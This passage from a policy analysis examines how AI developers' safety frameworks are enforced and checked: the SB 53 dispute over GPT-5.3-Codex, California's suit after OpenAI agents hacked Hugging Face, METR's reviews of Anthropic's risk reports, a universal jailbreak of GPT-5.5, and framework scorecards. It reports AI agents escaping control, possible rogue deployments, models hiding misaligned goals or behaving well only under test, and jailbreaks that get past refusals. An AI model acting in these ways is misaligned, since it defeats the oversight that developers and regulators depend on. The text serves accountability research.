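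The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts contrary to its developer's intentions. These safeguards matter even when only OpenAI's staff are using the model, because a model inclined to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company would be more likely to succeed if it could hack well.

OpenAI acknowledged that its Preparedness Framework could seem to require such safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that the framework did require them and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 had made binding (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law mostly requires a company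 to choose its own plan and be honest about it.

OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability on proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

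Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

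Even on OpenAI's reading, its case looks weak. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." It also reported that a US government testing center found the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. Neither result proves that the model had long-range autonomy in the sense OpenAI meant. But OpenAI added some safeguards because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, yet went without others because it lacked evidence of autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, those other safeguards would have applied on either reading.

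In OpenAI's favor, it disclosed the problem itself and had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months. OpenAI was somewhat reassured because the monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was not in real time, and OpenAI conceded that it didn't prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment.

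It is unclear how a court would treat the ambiguity. SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, which would be sensible here because OpenAI wrote the whole framework. But courts are also reluctant to impose penalties under unclear wording. If a court declined to penalize OpenAI on those grounds, every developer would have a reason to write an ambiguous framework.

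OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions. That would make the promise clearer, but it would also settle the dispute in OpenAI's favor for later models.

### The attorney general and the wider lawsuits

When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its best-known actions against OpenAI since then have concerned the Hugging Face attack. The office opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

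On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit, which accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

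Bonta built the case around two other claims rather than SB 53's fines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed.

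The older statute gives developers less reason to write an empty framework. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive, and a company can make such promises outside its framework. A developer that kept its framework bland but made bold claims in blog posts would still be exposed to legal action.

It could also make companies less willing to talk about danger. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, under the same statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance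 industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. If such cases succeed, lawyers may ask researchers to write less about what worries them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements encourages candor, but a company can comply with it by saying very little.

The Hugging Face attack also came from a model-testing environment inside OpenAI, so it involved much the same danger that the disputed clause addressed. This shows that the clause dealt with a serious risk, though not that OpenAI misread its framework in February. Prosecutors will need technical staff to judge clauses like it. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reported that Bonta's office was building such expertise through a program on AI oversight and accountability.

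### Separate documents for legal compliance

A developer can also limit its legal risk by writing one document to comply with the law and keeping other commitments in a separate, voluntary one. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, did this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, the thinner document mentioned earlier, and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them.

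Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon. Under the compliance framework, it would place the model in a risk tier, but on Gallagher's reading it wouldn't have to apply any particular safeguard. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would have to keep its ASL-3 protections in place and justify the remaining risk in a Risk Report. Dropping those protections would violate the policy, but California probably couldn't fine Anthropic for that under SB 53.

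There is a reasonable case for keeping Anthropic's legal framework separate from its voluntary policy, because the separation lets safety staff set difficult goals and revise them as they learn. If the voluntary policy were the legal framework, a Risk Report published a week late could be a violation, and a cautious lawyer would recommend a longer interval between reports or no fixed interval.

But it also means a law meant to make companies keep their safety promises doesn't cover some of the most important ones. The people who maintain the compliance framework might be doing paperwork while others do the safety work. That may be efficient, but the state would then be supervising the paperwork rather than the safety work.

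The evidence on whether the split protects ambitious commitments is mixed. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly because of its competitors, even though the promise was in its voluntary policy and not in the legal document. But the same revision introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic might have been less willing to promise if a late or incomplete one could bring a fine.

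OpenAI also publishes a compliance document alongside its Preparedness Framework, which complicates the Codex dispute. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the text that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. If the compliance document doesn't incorporate the disputed clause, ignoring the clause might not violate SB 53, unless OpenAI misled the public about it. In the replies Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that the law bound it to a different text.

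Later versions of companies' voluntary policies and legal documents should show why companies keep the two separate. If a company tries a new safeguard under its voluntary policy, finds that it works and then adds it to the legal document, the voluntary policy is a useful testing ground. If the legal document still omits safeguards that the company has routinely carried out for years, fear of promising something unworkable no longer explains the omission, and the company is probably just limiting its liability.

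## Whether outside evaluators challenge the developer's conclusions

Comparing a developer's legal framework with its voluntary policy shows what the developer is willing to promise, but not whether it is right about its models. To check that, someone outside the company would have to examine the evidence. Several developers now let outsiders do this, and the outsiders often disagree with them in print, though it is less clear how much the disagreements change.

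A challenge function is an arrangement in which someone can tell the developer it is wrong and the developer has to answer. The challenger needs access to the model and to the evidence behind the developer's conclusion, the competence to judge both, and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. The duty to answer matters just as much, because an evaluator who objects that a biology test was too easy has only given advice if the developer may release the model without replying. The developer doesn't have to agree, but it should have to write down what it changed or why it changed nothing.

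### What the Code gives outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. Samwald and colleagues define evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security.

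The Code entitles outside evaluators to adequate access, information and time, by the same standards that apply to the signatory's own test team. Where appropriate, they should see the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its internal activations, and test a version with as few safeguards as possible. If the model refuses every weapons question, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

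The usual minimum of 20 business days has to cover designing, fixing and running the tests and analyzing the results. Four weeks may be enough for a set of questions, but a team could hardly recruit novices, train them in laboratory safety and run a trial in that time. The signatory should allow longer for a method that needs it, though a launch date will usually create pressure to finish sooner.

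A signatory can't store or analyze the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without their permission. Otherwise it could collect the evaluators' questions and train its next model to answer them well.

Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It can't retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. It also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional reason, for instance that the findings would materially increase the risk.

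These rules should protect a researcher from a lawsuit or a blocked account, but they don't oblige the company to pick her again next year. Appendix 3.5 has no matching ban on retaliation against people who test a model before release, so these testers have to rely on their contracts.

A signatory can skip outside testing only if its model qualifies for the "similarly safe" exemption, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer in the earlier example might have to lower its limit on novices' success from 15 percent to 12 percent if nobody outside the company had checked its trials.

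A company could abuse this exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. But it has to justify the exception in its Model Report, and an official could ask to see the call and the terms.

The signatory chooses its evaluators and explains the choice to the AI Office. It must also give the office any available reports from the evaluators, who decide whether to publish them. The evaluators cannot veto a release, because the signatory makes that decision under Measure 4.2.

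The Code comes closest to requiring signatories to answer evaluators in Measure 7.2(3), under which they describe "whether and how" the evaluators' input informed their decision. A signatory might write that it considered the input carefully and then went ahead. Without amending the Code, the AI Office could make the provision much stronger by asking signatories to reply to each serious objection.

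### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published some of the most detailed outside reviews. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, an internal team's review of it and sample data from earlier assessments, and let METR interview key employees. METR also had the company complete a checklist of assumptions the argument seemed to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

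The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory be reasoning toward bad ends in an "instinctual" way that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published review listed 9 and 3. The number fell partly because Anthropic changed its report and partly because it settled some issues by explaining itself to METR privately. METR also asked for a summary of redacted evidence about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but kept the estimate secret. METR thought that was appropriate.

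The reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith. They warned that their methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR was more critical of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It objected that the model might behave well in artificial tests only because it recognized them. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. METR marked its position as "Uncertain" on one of the four main claims in Anthropic's argument, which was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

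METR dropped or downgraded several objections after private correspondence that Anthropic's public report didn't reflect, so readers of the report had no basis for revising their views in the same way. In one exchange, Anthropic admitted that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. METR then worried slightly less about that result, but slightly more about undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

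### Sixteen employees and one box

The sharpest disagreement was over a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, in which employees judged, among other things, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

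The most skeptical answer available to the 16 survey respondents was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." They would all have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40 percent or 1 percent. The survey could therefore have produced the same reassuring result whether the risk was small or alarming, which is very close to one of the signs of checkbox compliance set out earlier.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave less skeptical answers about whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the 16 believed it did. METR thought that following up only with these five could push answers in one direction, although it had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate.

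METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. From that evidence alone, METR would likely have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

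METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the fifth employee, and removed that objection from an updated version of the review. The correction would make the report more accurate without making the survey more informative. METR also recommended that the survey offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)," use neutral wording and include more respondents. The next survey will be a better test than the correction of whether Anthropic took METR's advice.

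METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but it also said the evidence was inadequate, so it seems unfair to call the reviews a rubber stamp. Their timing is a bigger weakness, because METR's review of Opus 4.6 relied partly on how the model had behaved since its public release, which nobody can know beforehand. If Anthropic had needed METR's agreement before the launch, METR would have had much weaker grounds for giving it.

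The reviews also take time. METR began the research automation review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published in May, about nine weeks after it started. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication and the power to redact, but used neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Assessments across companies and inside one

In the reviews, METR commented on an argument that Anthropic had written, but it made its own assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that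 the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad.

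The companies could also redact private information about themselves, and METR noted the redactions only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and has been unusually candid about these limits. Still, the companies had no duty to respond to the findings, and METR wrote that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

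After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company gave METR a different kind of access. METR published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. A company can evidently arrange outside access quickly when it has a strong reason to, but an investigation after an incident comes too late to challenge the decisions that led to it.

METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best recent test of the duty to answer. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR interviewed staff and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

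Anthropic's policy can require a delay once a model could compress two years of progress into one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that on her reading of the report and the policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. This was her own view, not METR's formal finding. Even if she is right, a delay would also depend on what competitors have, and Anthropic decides both whether the threshold has been crossed and whether the competitor condition is met.

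Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy. A challenge should produce this kind of answer, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily and set its own deadline of "the coming weeks." It had also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. Both concerns are plausible, but a regulator with access to the full text could still judge whether Anthropic's answer dealt with the redacted findings.

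### A fix that evaluators couldn't check

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking abilities. After six hours of expert effort, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the model's refusals across many requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute couldn't properly test that version before release.

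So the evaluator challenged the developer's safeguards, and the developer changed them. The only step missing from the public record is a second test of whether the evaluator can break the new version. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but its claim depended on testers it had selected, and Transformer points out that the company had no obligation to wait for the institute.

Appendix 3.5 would be more useful if officials interpreted "adequate time" to include retesting after a major fix. A retest needn't take another four weeks. If testers broke the old version in six hours, they could learn a lot from two or three days with the new one.

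### Testing a model and auditing a company

People use "external evaluation" to mean several kinds of work. In the weapons example, a tester would try to get instructions out of the model, a reviewer would ask whether low scores justify the claim that the model is safe, and an auditor would check whether the developer ran the trial it promised in its framework.

A good result from an audit, a review or a model test is little evidence of how the developer would do on the other two. If a developer kept rerunning a saturated biology test because its framework required it, an auditor would report full compliance, while a reviewer would object to the test. If another developer skipped a promised trial for a model that turned out to be harmless, a tester would find nothing wrong with the model, but an auditor should report the missing trial.

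The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators for testing but leaves the yearly assessment of the framework to the signatories themselves. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy and the audits under the White House accord check adherence.

The same distinction applies to Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor law. What they can achieve depends on whether the auditor may report that a framework is inadequate, who receives that report and whether the developer must reply. An auditor without those powers could still usefully expose false claims, but could not challenge a standard for being too easy to meet.

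### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Unlike someone who only receives the finished report, an evaluator who works inside the company could see how a conclusion develops and ask about drafts, and might notice that staff had stopped discussing a bad result.

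OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The agreements differ considerably, according to Mowshowitz:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
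| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI address unwelcome findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

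Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and can talk only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

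OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other researchers, and Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whatever the merits of those decisions, employees who know where the problems are may now be more careful about what they tell assessors, which would make even good formal access less useful.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and they are better than most earlier arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That would come much closer to checking whether the company learns from its tests.

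Anthropic was also bringing in evaluators in October. McCandlish said METR's November report was separate from that work, so the report doesn't show that Anthropic has kept its pledge. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that Amodei published a second essay around the beginning of December, which proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. Both companies' pledges remain voluntary, and no outsider can enforce a particular level of access.

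### Who pays, who chooses and who is qualified

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to soften its criticism. Suppose a small firm earns $3 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 percent. Publishing the report would cost the firm $1.2 million in expected annual revenue. The Code's ban on financial dependence should exclude a firm that gets most of its income from the developer it evaluates, but the Code sets no threshold for dependence.

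METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on those companies, because an organization that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, of which 12 were partnerships with developers. The three it produced without the company's involvement were all about Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, while developers control access to the most capable American models.

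Few organizations have the skills, staff and security to do outside evaluations. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, is assessing OpenAI's largest training run and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. These roles can all be worthwhile, but an official who wanted a second opinion on METR's work might struggle to find an evaluator who hadn't worked with METR.

One remedy is for a public body to assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fund that every large developer contributes to. Evaluators would then risk much less by criticizing a developer, since it couldn't hire someone else next time. But with only four or five qualified organizations, random assignment would often pick the evaluator the developer would have chosen. The fund would therefore also have to pay for training new evaluators, perhaps by supporting university teams that start with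 the free access after release under Measure 3.5.

Lawmakers could also set the terms that evaluators now negotiate one by one. A law could let developers withhold only genuine secrets from publication, require a public notice when a company ends an assessment early, and give the regulator an unredacted copy. The advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, offers METR's pilot as a model for Congress. The pilot is a good model for access, but Congress would have to stop companies from ending an assessment without public notice and require them to reply to evaluators' findings.

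Outside evaluation won't help much if the tests are unreliable. An outside team that reruns the developer's questions may repeat the developer's mistake, and both teams may get misleading results from a model that can detect when it is being tested. Regulators could measure how often evaluators miss things by giving them models with deliberately hidden abilities. They could also require outside evaluators to use different methods from the developer's. If each team would miss a dangerous ability 40 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 16 percent of the time, but that figure could stay close to 40 percent if they used the same questions.

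## Whether scorecards reward clauses over substance

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to see most of the evidence about its models, but anyone can read its safety framework, and several groups now grade these frameworks. The graders list what a good framework should contain, rate how well the text covers each item, and combine the ratings into a score. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks is simpler, recording which elements each framework contains without rating them.

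If graders score a company on the text of its safety framework, the company can raise its score by adding clauses. If it changes nothing else, the scorecard has encouraged checkbox compliance. How serious this problem is depends on what the graders count and whether they also look at what the company does.

### How the 65-criteria study works

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published the most detailed scorecard in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took their 65 criteria from an earlier paper that adapted the practices of industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. The criteria describe what those industries expect after decades of experience, so low scores for AI companies are no surprise.

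The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would show it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

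Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on it. A bare mention gets 10 percent, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider." The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters most. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published their reasons for every mark, so a reader who disagrees with a mark can look up the passage it was based on.

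In the first version of the study, scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. In the current version they run from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), and eight of the twelve companies score 20 percent or less. These are some of the results:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Median of all twelve | Best clause from any company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 18% | 54% |
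| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it had the best existing clause on every criterion.

Risk analysis is the weakest group. No company states the maximum risk it will accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped. Companies scored between 0 and 10 percent on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. All twelve companies scored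 zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Some of the scores are more out of date than others. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### What a company can gain by writing more

A company at the median in all four groups would score about 18 percent. If it copied the best governance clauses from its competitors and ran no new tests, its governance score would rise from 20 to 75 percent and its overall score to about 32 percent, a point or two behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

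Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade whether a framework describes a process and can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could earn marks for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who aren't competent. The researchers also can't see whether a company keeps its promises, and they warn that public grading might encourage companies to make strong ones mainly for their reputation.

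xAI shows how far the text and the conduct can diverge. It scored 75 percent for committing to disclose its risk assessments, yet the study also notes that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card after promising in its framework to share test results. On leadership's attitude to risk it scored 50 percent, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security." The Future of Life Institute's panel later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. (xAI didn't answer the institute's survey that year, so the panel may have missed something.)

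G42, an Emirati company, came third overall and scored 90 percent for its management risk committee and for its outside audits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Advice from people who know the marking scheme presumably helps a company score higher, though this doesn't show that Stelling and colleagues favored G42. They also found that companies outside the leading five had the best clause on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that a company with less capable models faces less pressure to carry out its promises, so it risks little by making ambitious ones.

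Adding text to a safety framework does carry legal risk where a law such as SB 53 enforces it. But Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of the separate document the company wrote for California, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. That was sensible for a study of everything the company promises, but it means the score includes promises California probably can't enforce.

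### What a missing clause shows

Defenders of these scorecards can reply that a missing clause is often a real gap. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is too dangerous to develop further. If her company's framework has a clause saying when development must stop, she can cite it and ask why the company isn't following it. Without that clause, she has only her own opinion, and outsiders have no promise to hold the company to.

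Eight of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less for a policy of halting development until safeguards are good enough. For most of them, the low score points to an important gap in the framework, whatever the company does in private. A low score is therefore better evidence that a framework is weak than a high score is that a company is safe.

The other four companies all scored 50 percent, which hides a large difference between OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches its critical thresholds. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable." OpenAI's statement is a promise with gaps, while xAI's mostly permits what the company could do anyway.

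Some clauses are also much harder to write than others. A skilled writer could draft a paragraph on safety culture in an afternoon. But to honestly set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit of 1 percent on successful jailbreaks, a company would have to measure how often jailbreaks succeed and accept that it might miss the target. No company scored above 10 percent for setting such a target. A framework that combined the best existing clauses would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, while good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. Governance may also be easier to put on paper.

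Careful grading can also show when a company removes promises. Google DeepMind's framework once gave double the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research. The next version referred only to "historical rates." xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. Both companies lost marks. The researchers acknowledge that either company may have learned something that justified its changes, but neither explained them clearly.

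### What international standards would ask

International risk standards offer another way to decide which gaps matter. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. It finds that the frameworks often fail to explain why thresholds are set where they are or how test results translate into estimates of the severity and likelihood of harm.

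A framework might rate a model "High" for both hacking and biological weapons. Under the standards, the company would have to show that the two labels stand for comparable levels of risk. If a scorecard gives marks just for having a "High" tier, the company could earn them without showing this.

The standards also require an organization to keep improving the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of its whole system for managing risk. Updating the framework every year wouldn't meet this requirement unless somebody had checked whether the framework was working. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most frameworks don't clearly address whether the responsible staff have enough resources, which the standards treat as essential.

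The standards include little on outside testing, and the general ones don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, whereas several AI frameworks address both. Standards bodies review ISO documents only about every five years. A company could also meet a standard only on paper, as the Nimrod's safety case did for a while. The comparison is most useful for improving a scorecard's questions. It isn't fully independent support for SaferAI's list, because SaferAI researchers worked on both.

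### Counting the promises a company keeps

Alder, Hazel and Yew are invented companies. The example assumes that graders have a list of 20 useful, equally important commitments and know which ones each company kept last year.

| | Promises made | Promises kept | Score for text | Share of promises kept | Average of the two | Kept, out of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 16 | 4 | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | 20% |
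| Hazel | 8 | 7 | 40% | 87.5% | about 64% | 35% |
| Yew | 1 | 1 | 5% | 100% | 52.5% | 5% |

Alder scores twice as high as Hazel on text alone, but Hazel leads if the graders also score whether each company did what it promised.

But adherence alone puts Yew first, because it made one easy promise and kept it. Averaging the two scores doesn't solve this, since Yew then ties with Alder. Counting how many of the 20 commitments each company both made and kept works better. Hazel then comes first, Alder second and Yew last, which seems right.

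Real commitments are hard to count because many are conditional. Suppose a company called Hazel kept seven of its eight promises, but five of those seven required action only if a model reached a capability threshold, and no model did. Only three promises were tested, and Hazel kept two of them. Graders should report the other five as untested, since nobody knows what Hazel would have done.

Scorers would also have to learn what happened inside each company, which they usually can't do from public documents. They might see that Alder never published a promised report but not know whether it ran a promised internal drill. An outside auditor could check the drill, and even an audit limited to whether a company followed its own procedures would fill in the missing column in the table.

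### Using experts to judge the frameworks

A year before the 65-criteria study, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposed relying more on expert judgment. Graders would grade a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, guided by 21 indicators. The criteria fall into three categories: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it), adherence, and assurance (roughly, whether outsiders can see enough to judge the framework).

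To score effectiveness, graders ask whether the company's tests and safeguards would plausibly lower risk, what evidence supports this, and whether relevant experts agree. They also look for safety margins and backup measures in case a test or safeguard fails. A capability threshold that no model could reach for years should score badly here, although it would earn marks on a checklist.

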